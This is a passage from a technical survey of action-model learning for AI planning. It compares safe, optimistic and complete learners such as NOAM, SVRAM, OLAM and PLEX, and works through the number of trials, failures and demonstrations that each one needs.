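Aineto and Scala also found the shortest plans for ten test tasks in each domain, using the true model and each learned model. The safe model's upper bound and the complete model's lower bound both reached the true length almost immediately in counters and block-grouping, and approached it more slowly in the other domains. N-SAM gave weaker upper bounds in four domains, including rover and shapes, where its model was too strict to solve any of the tasks.

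The difference between domains depends partly on where the observations fall. In counters and block-grouping, successes and failures tend to lie just on either side of the true boundary, so each one reveals a lot about where it is. In sailing and shapes, the agent moves through a largely unbounded space, and most observations are far from any boundary. A learner may therefore learn more from a few well-chosen trials than from many random ones.

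### An optimistic model that is not complete

NOAM's optimistic learner, SVRAM, does not need to know the orientations in advance. It looks for boundaries that separate successes from failures, but first it has to determine whether a fact or a quantity caused each failure. If a truck has no driver, its failure to move is not evidence of how much fuel it needs. Tightening the fuel limit because of that failure could exclude trips that would work.

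SVRAM assigns blame with the help of the safe model, whose preconditions are at least as strict as the true ones. Suppose the truck needs a driver as well as enough fuel, and the agent has learned this from the three trips:

| Failed attempt | Facts satisfy the safe model? | Quantities satisfy the safe model? | Cause recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver present, 20 units for 25 km | Yes | No | A quantity |
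| No driver, 60 units for 25 km | No | Yes | A fact |
| No driver, 20 units for 25 km | No | No | Unknown for now |

SVRAM sets the unknown cases aside and reconsiders them at the end of each episode, when new successes may have loosened the safe model.

When an action fails because of facts, SVRAM records a list of the literals that were false, at least one of which must be a precondition. Later successes shorten the list. Each failure adds only one record, whereas VSLAM's alternative precondition lists can multiply.

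For failures due to quantities, SVRAM uses a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points with a flat boundary that lies as far as possible from both. The procedure for each action is:

1. Find the failure closest to the successes.
2. Draw a boundary that separates this failure from all the successes.
3. Set aside every failure that the boundary excludes.
4. Repeat until no failures remain, then remove any boundary that another one makes redundant.

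The action's numeric precondition is that the state must lie on the successful side of every remaining boundary.

This gives a plausible guess at the true region, but not an upper bound on it. If the drone has succeeded in taking a photograph from (2, 3) and failed from (14, 6), the support vector machine places its boundary halfway between those points, at 4x + y = 36.5. The model then forbids a photograph from (9, 5), where it would succeed, and allows one from (0, 30), where it would fail. NASCAL's complete model still allows (9, 5), because it excludes only the points that the failure has ruled out.

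Mordoch and colleagues measured both of NOAM's models after 80 training episodes in nine domains. The test data combined valid plans with random actions, 40% of which were impossible.

| Domain | Recall of safe preconditions | Recall of optimistic preconditions | Precision of optimistic preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Depots | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Driverlog | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
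| Farmland | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Minecraft pogo stick | 0.36 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Rovers | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sailing | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Satellite | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Minecraft wooden sword | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The optimistic preconditions allowed far more valid actions than the safe preconditions did, and few invalid actions. But their recall was between 0.83 and 0.99 in eight of the nine domains, so they ruled out some actions that would have worked. If a planner finds no plan with SVRAM's model, the task may still be solvable. The perfect recall in Driverlog does not prove that the model is complete, because it was measured only on the states tested.

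### Four sticks or four more sticks

SVRAM can also learn the wrong effects. In the wooden sword domain, crafting sticks adds 4 to the agent's supply. During training, the agent always crafted sticks when it had none, so the count went from 0 to 4. NOAM uses linear regression to learn numeric effects for both models, and from these examples it learned that crafting sets the count to 4.

The mistake is harmless in the safe model, which allows crafting only when the agent has no sticks. The optimistic model drops that restriction but keeps the incorrect effect. If the agent already has three sticks, the model predicts that it will have four after crafting, but it will actually have seven. Two other actions in the domain had similar errors.

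This is the same ambiguity as in the change from x = 1 to x = 3. NASCAL's complete model would keep both "add 4" and "set to 4" as possible effects, while SVRAM chooses one. Crafting sticks again while already holding some would show which is right.

### Inventing failures

Support vector machines need examples of failures as well as successes, but an offline learner may have no failures. Watted and colleagues tried generating artificial ones. One method expands the convex hull by a chosen amount and treats points on the new surface as failures. The other assumes that an action would have failed in any state where the agent did something else, unless the state lies inside the action's hull.

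With 50 traces in a Minecraft domain, the second method solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 12% for N-SAM. Part of the gain may have come from the new learner also dropping every negative precondition on facts. In the sailing domain, every plan the second method produced was invalid, so it solved none of the problems, while N-SAM solved 97%. The action for saving a person has strict numeric preconditions, which the invented failures did not reproduce.

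## What a failed trial buys, and why a purely cautious agent stops learning

The sailing results showed that invented failures can badly mislead a learner, so evidence about failure usually has to come from real attempts. An agent that acts only on its safe model avoids attempts that might fail, but the model will not improve because those actions produce no new information.

### Why safe actions reveal nothing

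Suppose VSLAM's safe model allows an action in state s. Then s contains every literal in the lower preconditions P, and the action leads to exactly the state s′ that the model predicts. VSLAM's update rules leave all four boundaries where they were:

- The lower preconditions keep every literal of P that is in s, which is all of them.
- The upper preconditions lose an alternative Q only if s does not satisfy it. Each Q has survived every earlier success, so all its literals are in P and therefore in s.
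- The lower effects gain any literal that became true, but they already contain all of these, since the model predicted the change.
- The upper effects keep every literal that is true in s′. Each of them is either a certain effect, which the action has just made true, or a literal in P that was true before and has stayed true.

The same conclusion follows from Aineto and Scala's theorem that the safe model allows only the transitions that all consistent models share. An observation can eliminate a model only if that model predicted something else, and all consistent models predict the same outcome for these transitions.

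A convex hull behaves the same way. If the truck drives 30 km with 50 units of fuel, the new success lies halfway between two earlier trips, so the hull does not change. The optimistic bound does not change either, because every convex region that contains the earlier trips already contained this one. The agent also learns nothing about effects, because the earlier trips ended with 30 and 10 units of fuel and the effect is linear, so this one had to end with 20.

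The gripper that has seen only A stacked on B runs out of safe actions almost at once. While building the three-block tower, it gets stuck holding the third block. It can't even put the block back down, because it has never seen put-down. A single attempt at the forbidden last step, stacking the third block, would succeed and remove ontable(y) from the list of preconditions for stacking.

Unless the agent makes stronger assumptions, as OffLAM does, its coverage can grow only if someone supplies another demonstration or the agent tries an action that might fail.

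Even an agent that explores misses some chances to learn when it solves tasks safely. Mordoch and colleagues compared NOAM, which uses its optimistic model only when the safe one yields no plan, with a version that always plans optimistically. Over all of training, the always-optimistic version solved 66% of the problems in the rovers domain, against 56% for NOAM, and 44% against 40% in the satellite domain. They traced the difference to problems that both versions solved, where NOAM learned nothing from its safe plans but the other version sometimes learned from its optimistic ones. NOAM was ahead in the other seven domains, so the missed learning does not usually outweigh the benefit of a reliable plan.

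### Twelve trials and three failures

To see how much an agent has to risk to learn an action's preconditions, suppose an action has three preconditions and has succeeded once in a world with 12 facts. Its lower list contains 12 literals, one for each fact, and as far as the agent knows, any subset of them could be the true preconditions.

The agent can test a literal by trying the action in the successful state with only that literal changed, so only that change could explain a failure. Testing all 12 literals takes 12 trials, of which nine succeed and three fail.

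No method can guarantee finishing in fewer than 12 trials, because there are 4,096 possible lists and each trial has only two outcomes. Identifying the three preconditions also takes at least three failures. To prove that a literal is required, the agent needs a failure in which that literal was the only real precondition missing, and each failure can prove this for only one literal.

Each success doubles the number of states in which the safe model allows the action, so nine successes raise it from 1 to 512 of the 4,096. Each failure halves the number in which the complete model allows it, so three failures lower it from 4,096 to the same 512. All the new coverage therefore comes from the successes. The agent uses the failures to decide when to stop testing and to prove that some tasks are impossible. But it does not know in advance which nine literals are irrelevant, so it cannot get the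 successes without risking failures.

This count depends on SAM's assumptions about actions and observations. It is also valid only if a failed trial changes and damages nothing and, most importantly, if the agent can reach every test state.

In the gripper's world, the agent cannot test holding(x) on its own, because no state makes it the only missing literal. A block that the gripper is not holding must be standing somewhere, which makes other candidate preconditions false as well. Reaching a test state may also require actions the agent has not yet learned.

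The number of failed trials rises steeply if the agent cannot choose its test states. Suppose all 12 literals are real preconditions and the agent only ever meets states in which exactly six of them are missing. The action fails in all 924 such combinations, and the agent can never deduce the next failure from the previous ones, because the six literals that are present might be the only preconditions. After all 924 failures, 1,586 of the 4,096 possible precondition lists still fit the results, whereas twelve well-chosen trials would have left only one.

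### The cost of the first success

Without a first success, the agent has no working state to vary. If the action requires a particular value for each of the 12 facts, it works in only one of 4,096 states. Each failure rules out only the state where it happened, so the agent may fail 4,095 times before it knows which state works. Mehta and colleagues compare this to guessing an unknown password. A single demonstration would reduce the worst case to 12 failures, one for each fact.

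The number of preconditions matters more here than the number of facts. If the action requires only three literals, it works in one state out of eight, and an agent that tries it in random states will fail seven times on average before it succeeds. This again assumes that the agent can reach such varied states.

### Learning from enough demonstrations instead

An agent that must not fail can wait for more demonstrations. Stern and Juba calculate how many traces are enough for a safe model that will probably solve most tasks. They assume that the traces and the later tasks come independently from the same distribution, and that every trace reaches its goal. The required number of traces is

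m ≥ (2 ln d) × |A| / ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

where |A| is the number of concrete actions, |X| is the number of state variables and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the traces produce a model that finds a plan for a new solvable task with probability at least 1 − ε.

The proof divides the risk between two ways of missing a plan:

1. A needed action may appear in no trace. Stern and Juba set aside actions that occur in less than a fraction ε/(2|A|) of traces, since all of these together affect at most ε/2 of the tasks. Any more common action is very unlikely to be absent from all m traces.
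2. The learned preconditions may be too strict. A set of preconditions that would block more than ε/2 of the tasks has a chance of at least ε/2 of conflicting with each new trace, so it is unlikely to survive m of them. The number of possible sets is finite, which lets Stern and Juba bound the chance that any bad one survives.

With three blocks, the gripper has 18 concrete actions and 16 true-or-false facts. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 6,400 traces, even though the world has only 22 reachable states. The bound is high because it must hold for any distribution of traces, including very repetitive ones. A learner progresses much faster with varied demonstrations. If each of the nine irrelevant literals in the earlier example were false in a random half of the successes, four more successes would on average leave fewer than one of them in the list. The bound also treats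 stack(A, B) and stack(B, C) as unrelated actions, whereas a learner of action schemas can pool evidence from both.

An agent can also use the bound to interpret the absence of a plan. If a fraction μ of tasks are solvable, the probability that a task is solvable when the safe model yields no plan is at most

εμ / (1 − μ(1 − ε))

If 90% of tasks are solvable and the planner fails to find a plan for 10% of those (ε = 0.1), then 47% of the tasks it finds no plan for are still solvable. Failing to find a plan is therefore weak evidence that a task is impossible. Reducing the 47% to 5% would take about 17 times as many traces.

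The guarantee covers only the kinds of tasks that the demonstrator solves. If the demonstrator never builds a three-block tower, the agent may still be unable to plan one, however many traces it learns from.

### Starting from optimism

An agent without a demonstrator can start with a permissive model and correct it when actions fail. Mehta and colleagues trace this approach to "optimism under uncertainty" in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. One of its best-known forms is R-MAX, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. R-MAX assumes that any action whose outcomes it has not yet estimated accurately leads to the highest possible reward. The agent therefore has a reason to try such actions, and it either earns a high reward or learns something.

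*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) shows how an agent without this optimism can miss a better path forever. The agent repeatedly crosses a small network by one of three paths. The cost of each link is a weighted sum of three numbers, which the agent knows, but it doesn't know the weights. It first takes the middle path, which costs 13. A natural set of weights fits everything it has seen and predicts a cost of 14 for the top path, so it keeps taking the middle path, even though the top path costs 12. An agent that recognises which costs it can't yet deduce, and provisionally sets them to zero, tries the top path next and discovers its lower cost.

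Walsh and Littman (2008), in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, studied the same problem for planning actions. They show that an agent cannot, in general, learn these actions efficiently from its own experience, but that it can if the preconditions are short. If a teacher provides solution traces on demand, the agent can efficiently learn actions with preconditions of any length. As the password example shows, short preconditions help because they make the first success easy to find, and a teacher helps by supplying that success directly.

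### A planning loop with a limited number of mistakes

Mehta and colleagues extend the result for short preconditions to other kinds of action model. Their learner has one-sided error, meaning that it may make inclusion mistakes but never exclusion mistakes. It works through a series of tasks as follows:

1. Start with the most general model in the assumed class.
2. Take the next task and look for a plan. If the model contains none, report that the task is impossible.
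3. Carry out the plan, comparing each predicted transition with what happens.
4. At the first difference, abandon the plan and switch to the most general model that excludes this false prediction and all earlier ones.
5. Return to step 2.

They call this mistake-bounded planning, because for suitable classes of model the number of faulty plans grows only polynomially with the size of the domain. The bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes occur, so an agent might complete thousands of tasks before an unusual one exposes an old error.

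It is enough for the learner's model to always include every transition of some adequate model. An adequate model is safe and has a plan for every solvable goal of the relevant kind. If the planner finds no plan using the learner's model, this proves that the task is impossible. The learner doesn't need to find the true model, and it can remain wrong about any action that its plans never use.

Step 4 requires a single most general model that fits the failures. Mehta and colleagues prove that, for a finite class, such a model always exists if and only if the union of any two models in the class is also in the class. Ordinary precondition lists do not meet this condition because they cannot express "or", which is also why VSLAM has to split its upper boundary into alternatives.

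Their solution is to describe an action as a collection of small rules, each involving at most k variables. A rule specifies what the action does when certain variables have certain values, and the model allows any transition that at least one rule produces. The learner starts with every possible rule and deletes any that produce a false prediction. Each mistake removes at least one rule, so the learner cannot make more mistakes than there are initial rules.

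The guarantee is more useful in large domains than in small ones. For one action, 12 true-or-false facts and k = 3, there are about 166,000 possible rules, far more than the 4,096 states the agent could try. With 30 facts, there are about 3 million rules but over a billion states. The rule counts are upper limits on the number of mistakes, and the actual number may be much lower because one failure can delete many rules at once.

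### Abstaining and guessing

Li and colleagues describe a more careful kind of learner, called KWIK for "knows what it knows". For each case, it must either give a correct answer or say "I don't know", after which someone tells it the answer. The less often it abstains, the better its performance.

One general method is to keep a version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with every observation so far, and predict only when they all agree. Otherwise the agent says "I don't know", and the outcome it then observes eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a class of |H| hypotheses needs at most |H| − 1 such answers. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. Ten patrons can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the owner abstains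 at most 89 times before predicting every night correctly.

An agent with a safe model and a complete model can answer in the same way, abstaining wherever the two disagree. But a KWIK learner receives the answer after abstaining, whereas this agent gets it only by trying the action.

Mehta and colleagues prove that KWIK learners can efficiently learn strictly fewer kinds of concept than optimistic learners with one-sided error. Any KWIK learner can become an optimistic one by predicting "yes" whenever it would have abstained. It then makes no exclusion mistakes and no more inclusion mistakes than it had abstentions. However, only the optimistic learner can efficiently learn disjunctions, which are conditions that hold if at least one of several literals is true.

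Suppose an action works if at least one of 12 two-position switches is in its correct position, but the agent doesn't know which positions are correct. The action fails in only one of the 4,096 settings, where every switch is wrong. The optimistic learner always predicts success until it sees that failure, so it is wrong at most once, and the mistake reveals the correct position of every switch. Until it sees the failure, the KWIK learner can't be sure that a new setting will work, so it abstains. If the failing setting comes last, it abstains 4,095 times.

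Mehta and colleagues conclude that KWIK is too conservative for learning action models. Whether they are right depends partly on the consequences of a trial. In the switch example, the action would have worked on all 4,095 occasions when the KWIK learner abstained, so an agent that tried it would not have failed once. If only failures do harm, the optimistic learner clearly does better. If each trial takes an hour of a laboratory's time, the number of abstentions may matter more.

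Optimism does badly on conjunctions, where all the literals must be true. If all 12 switches have to be correct, the action works in only one setting, and the optimistic learner may fail 4,095 times, as in the password example. A KWIK learner does no better. A learner that may err in either direction makes only one mistake, because it can predict failure everywhere until it is shown the setting that works. But an agent learning alone would never try an action it expects to fail, so someone else has to show it that setting.

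This is awkward for planning because ordinary preconditions are conjunctions. Optimism is practical when the preconditions are short or the agent has already seen the action succeed. Otherwise, a demonstration can prevent an enormous number of failures. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison start from a framework in which the agent depends on a teacher's demonstrations, then add the agent's own exploration by using a learner that combines KWIK with learning from mistakes.

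### Exchanging failures for trials

An agent can also choose a point between never making a mistake and always guessing. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, calculate how many abstentions a learner can avoid if it may make a few mistakes. For one permitted mistake, their basic method works as follows:

1. Count how many of the remaining hypotheses predict success and how many predict failure.
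2. If the smaller group has fewer than √|H| members, answer with the larger group. Otherwise, abstain.
3. Remove every hypothesis that was wrong.
4. After a mistake, abstain whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree.

Each abstention before the mistake removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so at most √|H| abstentions can come before it. The mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, so at most √|H| abstentions can follow. Sayedi and colleagues reduce the limit on total abstentions from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|) by adjusting the threshold during learning. With k permitted mistakes, the general limit on abstentions is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

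For the 4,096 precondition lists that remain after one success with 12 facts, these formulas give:

| Mistakes permitted | Abstentions that are always enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,095 |
| 1 | about 91 |
| 2 | 48 |
| 3 | 32 |
| 12 | 0 |

The first allowed mistake saves far more than any later one. The figures do not apply directly to an agent acting alone, because some of the mistakes are wrong predictions of failure, which the agent could discover only by seeing someone else succeed. They are also based on the states arriving in the worst possible order. An agent that can choose its test states needs only 12 trials, though all of them may fail.

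The calculation is closely related to the puzzle of finding the highest floor of a building from which a dropped egg survives. With one egg and 100 floors, the only reliable method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, which may take 100 drops. With two eggs, 14 drops are enough. With plenty of eggs, halving the range each time takes seven drops but may break an egg on almost every drop.

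An agent looking for the smallest amount of fuel that will get a truck a given distance faces the same choice. If the truck may run out only once, the agent has to reduce the fuel in small steps and will make many successful trips before it finds the limit. If the truck may run out several times, the agent can take larger steps and find the limit sooner.

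## Choosing which experiment to run

An agent that can choose its test states needs far fewer trials than one that reaches them by chance. It has to decide which test is worth running and then reach a state where it can run that test.

*Learning by Experimentation* (Gil, 1994) describes EXPO, an early program that runs experiments only after something goes wrong. EXPO starts with hand-written action models that lack some preconditions or effects. For example, a model might omit the fact that a door must be unlocked before the robot can open it. When the robot fails to open a locked door, EXPO lists the conditions that held every time the action worked before, then runs experiments to find the missing precondition. If a fact has changed unexpectedly, EXPO treats every action since it last checked that fact as a possible cause, and repeats those actions while monitoring the fact.

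EXPO investigates only gaps that have caused a surprise. In one of Gil's tests in a robot planning domain, EXPO could carry out its plans for every test problem after 40 training problems, although it had not found all the missing preconditions. In Mehta and colleagues' terms, it had learned an adequate model for those tasks. An agent meant to learn everything it can about its actions has to look for gaps before they cause a surprise.

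### What OLAM keeps track of

OLAM, the online learner that Lamanna and colleagues published in 2021, plans its own experiments. It assumes that the agent observes every state fully and that no action has a negative precondition. For each action schema, it keeps the following sets of facts:

| Set | Starting value | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preconditions | Every fact | Remove facts that were false beforehand | No change |
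| Certain effects | Empty | Add every change observed | No change |
| Possible positive effects | Every fact | Keep only facts that were true before and after | No change |
| Possible negative effects | Every fact | Keep only facts that were false before and after | No change |
| Failure records | Empty | No change | Add the set of candidate preconditions that were false |

A positive effect makes a fact true, and a negative effect makes it false. Each failure record contains at least one real precondition, as in VSLAM and SVRAM.

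In the gripper example, after one observation of A being stacked on B, OLAM has three candidate preconditions left for stack(x, y): holding(x), clear(y) and ontable(y). OLAM assumes that preconditions are never negated, so it excludes the eight negated candidates that SAM kept. Five facts changed when the action succeeded, so they are certain effects. The only other possible positive effect is ontable(y), and five facts, such as holding(y), remain possible negative effects.

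OLAM combines the candidate preconditions with the certain effects to form a working model, which the agent uses to move around while it learns.

### When an attempt can reveal something

OLAM considers an action worth trying in a state if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. **A new combination is missing.** Some candidate preconditions are false, and no failure record contains exactly the same set.
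2. **A positive effect could show.** All the candidate preconditions are true, and some possible positive effect is currently false.
3. **A negative effect could show.** All the candidate preconditions are true, and some possible negative effect is currently true.

The action can fail only under the first condition. Under the other two, it is certain to work, and the agent performs it to learn what it changes.

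The second condition can never hold under these update rules. A possible positive effect was true before every success, so it is also a candidate precondition. If all the candidate preconditions are true, every possible positive effect is already true.

The third condition is consistent with the earlier result that safe actions reveal nothing, because that result relied on negative preconditions. If a fact was false before every successful use of an action, SAM requires it to be false whenever the action is used again. Its safe model therefore never allows the action in a state where a possible negative effect could be observed. OLAM drops that requirement, so its working model allows more actions but may be wrong about what they make false.

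The first condition is also looser than it needs to be. Suppose the agent has already learned that stack does not require ontable(y), and has recorded one failure in which only holding(x) was missing. It can then deduce that any attempt without holding(x) will fail. But if clear(y) is missing too, the combination is new, so OLAM still counts the attempt as worth making. It may fail at stacking three times, once for each combination of missing preconditions, when two failures would be enough. With ten real preconditions, it could fail 1,023 times instead of ten.

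### Travelling safely to a risky test

The state the agent needs for a test is often several actions away. OLAM gets there as follows:

1. Use the working model to plan a route to any state in which some action meets one of the conditions.
2. If there is no such route, stop learning.
3. Follow the route, updating the sets after each action.
4. If an action fails on the way, record the failure and return to step 1.
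5. On arrival, try the chosen action, update the sets and return to step 1.

For step 1, OLAM writes all the useful states as one long goal, made of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative names an action and lists the facts that should be true and false when the agent tries it. One alternative for stack(A, B) is:

holding(A) and clear(B) and not ontable(B)

The agent can test whether the lower block has to be on the table. Starting with A, B and C all on the table, it uses the working model to plan pick-up(B), stack(B, C), pick-up(A). It then tries stack(A, B), which is not allowed under that model. The attempt succeeds, which removes ontable(y) from the candidate preconditions and completes the three-block tower that SAM could not plan.

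Before this last step, the agent used only actions whose candidate preconditions were all true. It then took its one deliberate risk in a state it had chosen so that, if the action failed, ontable(y) would be the only possible explanation.

OLAM does not rank the alternatives, so it might start by trying either to unstack a block or to stack one it is not holding. The number of alternatives can also be very large, since an action with n candidate preconditions has up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of missing preconditions for every choice of objects. The version of OLAM in AMLGym, a software package for comparing action model learners, considers at most 10,000 alternatives by default and discards the rest.

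### How the journey can fail

Suppose stacking works only with a lamp on, and picking up a block switches the lamp off. In the agent's only trace, the lamp was already off when the gripper picked up A. The gripper then switched the lamp on and stacked A on B. OLAM correctly includes "the lamp is on" among the candidate preconditions of stack. But the lamp did not change during pick-up, so switching it off is only a possible negative effect, and the working model leaves it out.

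The agent now faces three blocks on the table with the lamp on, and starts the same plan as before. The gripper picks up B and the lamp goes off. The next step, stack(B, C), fails, so the agent never reaches the state where it meant to run its test. SAM would have avoided this failure because it would have allowed pick-up only with the lamp off.

The agent could have avoided the failure by making a new plan when it saw the lamp go off, but OLAM's published procedure abandons a route only when an action fails. The agent could also have noticed that the starting state was already useful. Picking up B was certain to work and might switch off the lamp, so it met the third condition. A planner that ends its route at the first useful state would have run that experiment immediately. An undiscovered effect can disrupt a route only if the route passes through a useful state without stopping, or if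 OLAM has discarded the alternative that describes that state.

### The second, more conservative model

When OLAM stops, it returns the working model and a conservative model, which has the same preconditions and positive effects but includes every possible negative effect. In the lamp example, picking up a block switches off the lamp in the conservative model, so a planner using that model would switch the lamp on again before stacking. The plan would work whether or not the effect was real.

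Lamanna and colleagues prove that plans made with the conservative model work from any state and with any set of objects. The proof assumes that preconditions and goals mention only positive facts, so an unexpected true fact cannot make them fail. The result holds at every stage of learning, so the conservative model is also the one to use if the agent has to stop learning early.

The working model has a different guarantee, which holds only once OLAM has no useful state left to visit. From the agent's final state, with the same objects, the model then allows exactly the plans that really work. If a planner finds no plan for a goal, the goal can't be reached from that state. VSLAM needs a separate complete model to establish this, whereas OLAM does so by running every experiment it can get to. If OLAM has discarded alternatives or its planner has run out of time, OLAM may stop too soon, and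 the guarantee no longer applies.

### Results on 23 domains

Lamanna and colleagues tested OLAM in simulation on 23 standard planning domains. They scored the learned lists of preconditions and effects rather than the transitions. Precision here is the share of learned items that are in the true model, and recall is the share of the true model's items that OLAM learned.

In 14 domains, OLAM needed one small problem to learn its final model, and it never needed more than five. It recovered the true model exactly in five domains, including the blocks world. Recall was perfect in every domain except planetary rover, where some actions make the same fact both true and false. OLAM assumes this cannot happen.

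The paper's text gives OLAM's average precision as 0.99 and its average recall as 0.92, but the results for the individual domains average 0.92 for precision and 0.99 for recall. The second pair fits how OLAM works, since it may keep unnecessary preconditions but never removes a real one. A version that explored at random averaged 0.45 for precision and 0.63 for recall. Those two figures may also be swapped, but both are far below OLAM's.

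Many of the negative effects in the conservative model were not real. In the blocks world, only 43% were in the true model, and in two domains only 10% were. Most of the extra effects are harmless, because they apply to facts that are already false whenever the action works. Lamanna and colleagues also tried assuming that an action can make a fact false only if it requires that fact to be true. This removed all the extra effects, but in the gold-mining domain it also removed some real ones, so the model was no longer conservative.

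The paper does not report how many of OLAM's trials failed. It lists OLAM as using fewer actions in 12 of 13 domains than FAMA, the offline learner that ran out of memory in Aineto and Scala's tests, but these counts appear to leave out failures. In Hanoi, the puzzle of moving discs between pegs, FAMA received ten traces of ten states each, or about 100 actions. The paper lists OLAM as using 96 fewer, which leaves about four. Because moving a disc has four preconditions, OLAM needed at least four failures and one success, plus a failure for every other combination of missing preconditions it could reach. The comparison shows that OLAM makes good use of its successful actions, but it does not measure the risk OLAM takes to get them.

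### Preconditions that no experiment can remove

OLAM's precision fell short of 1 because it kept some false preconditions. In Hanoi it learned five preconditions instead of four. The extra one is almost certainly that the disc or peg under the moving disc must be larger than that disc. To prove this condition unnecessary, the agent would have to lift a disc off a smaller one, but it can never reach a state where a disc sits on a smaller one because the rules forbid placing it there.

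Lamanna and colleagues trace the extra preconditions to static facts, which no action can change. Suppose every road in a delivery problem runs both ways. Whenever a truck drives from x to y, there is also a road from y to x, so the learner keeps the return road as a precondition. Because no action can remove a road, the mistake makes no difference within this problem. In a city with one-way streets, however, the model would forbid possible trips. The agent could correct the model by driving down a single one-way street, but only after someone has placed it in such a city.

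### Travelling by an optimistic model

*Efficient Learning of Action Models for Planning*, by Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, takes the opposite approach to travel with planned exploration (PLEX), in which the agent sets its own tasks. The paper's mistake-bounded planner needs someone to supply them.

PLEX starts with the optimistic collection of small rules described earlier, which can predict several outcomes for the same action. A state is informative if the model predicts at least two different outcomes for some action there. The agent then repeats these steps:

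1. Write a set of goals that together cover all the informative states.
2. Use the optimistic model to plan a route to one of them. If there is no route to any, stop.
3. Follow the route and delete any rule that made a false prediction. If this changes the model, return to step 1.
4. If the agent arrives without a surprise, try the action whose outcome is in doubt, delete the rules that were wrong and return to step 1.

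Suppose one rule predicts that pressing a button turns on a lamp if the battery is in. Another predicts that pressing the button changes nothing if the cover is open. The two rules conflict only when the battery is in, the cover is open and the lamp is off, so the agent makes that state its goal. Whatever happens when it presses the button, the agent will have to discard at least one of the rules.

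OLAM tries to limit the risk of error to the last step of its plan, but a PLEX agent may be wrong at any step. This hardly matters for learning, because an unexpected result before the last step also removes a rule. Mehta and colleagues prove that the number of planning attempts grows only polynomially with the size of the domain, but it can still be large. With 12 facts and rules of up to three variables, the 166,000 or so initial rules for one action form about 14 billion pairs that might conflict.

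An optimistic plan can also reach states that a cautious one cannot. Before any of an agent's actions have succeeded, its working model is empty, so OLAM can only try actions in the current state. PLEX can already make long plans, although most of them will be wrong.

PLEX assumes that if the agent can get from one state to another, it can also get back. This is false when the robot drops and breaks a glass, or when a failure leaves it stuck. OLAM's guarantee does not need this assumption because it covers only what the agent can still do from its final state. However, an agent that gets stuck early may satisfy the guarantee after learning very little.

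### Ruling out pointless attempts

NOAM takes a simpler approach, which avoids planning a journey to an experiment. When it has no plan that works, it looks at the actions available in the current state and rules out those whose success or failure it can already predict. Mordoch and colleagues call an action uninformative if any of these tests applies:

1. The safe model allows the action, so it will succeed.
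2. The facts in the current state violate the optimistic model's preconditions, so it will fail.
3. Adding the current quantities to the convex hull of past successes would enclose a known failure, so it will fail.

The truck from the earlier examples illustrates the third test. It has completed trips of 10 km with 40 units of fuel, 50 km with 60 units and 20 km with 90 units, and it has failed to drive 25 km with 20 units. An attempt to drive 20 km with 10 units must fail, because if it succeeded, the permitted region would have to include the hull of all four successes, and that hull contains the failed trip. Driving 10 km with 20 units passes the test, because the enlarged hull would not contain the failed trip.

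NOAM does not use the boundaries of its support vector machines to rule out attempts, because those boundaries exclude some states where the action would work. The second test therefore checks only facts, and the third uses the convex hull instead.

The tests also allow the experiment that would correct the mistake about crafting sticks, because crafting them while already holding some counts as informative.

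If every action in the current state is uninformative, NOAM picks one at random, even one known to fail. It may therefore take a long time to reach a state with an informative action. In the experiments, exploration in an episode ended after 100 successful steps or 50,000 failed attempts. Allowing that many failures is reasonable only in a simulator. Even so, preferring informative actions raised NOAM's success rate in seven of the nine domains.

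### Ranking experiments by expected information

OLAM and NOAM treat every informative action alike, but some experiments reveal much more than others. Expected information gain measures the difference. For a trial that succeeds with probability p, and whose result each hypothesis predicts with certainty, success or failure provides on average

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

The maximum is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely.

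The earlier action with 12 candidate preconditions has 4,096 possible precondition lists. If every list is equally likely, a trial with one candidate missing has an even chance of success and provides one bit of information. A trial with two missing provides 0.81 bits. With all 12 missing, the action works only if it has no preconditions, so the trial provides about 0.003 bits. All three trials would satisfy OLAM's first condition.

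The best experiment depends on how likely the agent thinks each candidate is to be a real precondition. If each has a one in four chance, leaving out two at once provides 0.99 bits of information, compared with 0.81 for leaving out one, but it raises the risk of failure from 25% to 44%. The agent gains about 2.3 bits per expected failure by leaving out two and 3.2 by leaving out one. If it wants to limit its failures, it may therefore do better with the less informative experiment.

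The software package information-gain-aml, for *CNF/SAT-based information-theoretic online action model learning*, uses this kind of ranking. It stores what the agent knows as logical formulas and by default picks the action with the highest expected information gain. It can also look several steps ahead to find useful states that are further away, but this takes longer to compute.

### Choosing actions on which hypotheses disagree

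OHCAM, which Jeffrey Jewett, William Solow and Sandhya Saisubramanian published in August 2026, ranks experiments by disagreement. It can learn conditional effects, which occur only in certain situations, and effects on objects that the action does not name. In one example, a robot wipes a plate. A clean sponge cleans the plate, a dirty one makes it dirtier, and the wiping knocks off a can standing on the plate.

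OHCAM starts with simple hypotheses and adds conditions only when the data call for them. It gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to

α^(number of conditions) × ε^(number of wrong predictions)

where α and ε are between 0 and 1. Simpler hypotheses therefore start with more weight, and each wrong prediction reduces a hypothesis's weight without eliminating it. If ε is 0.1, one misread observation makes the correct hypothesis ten times less likely but, unlike in a version space, later observations can restore its lead.

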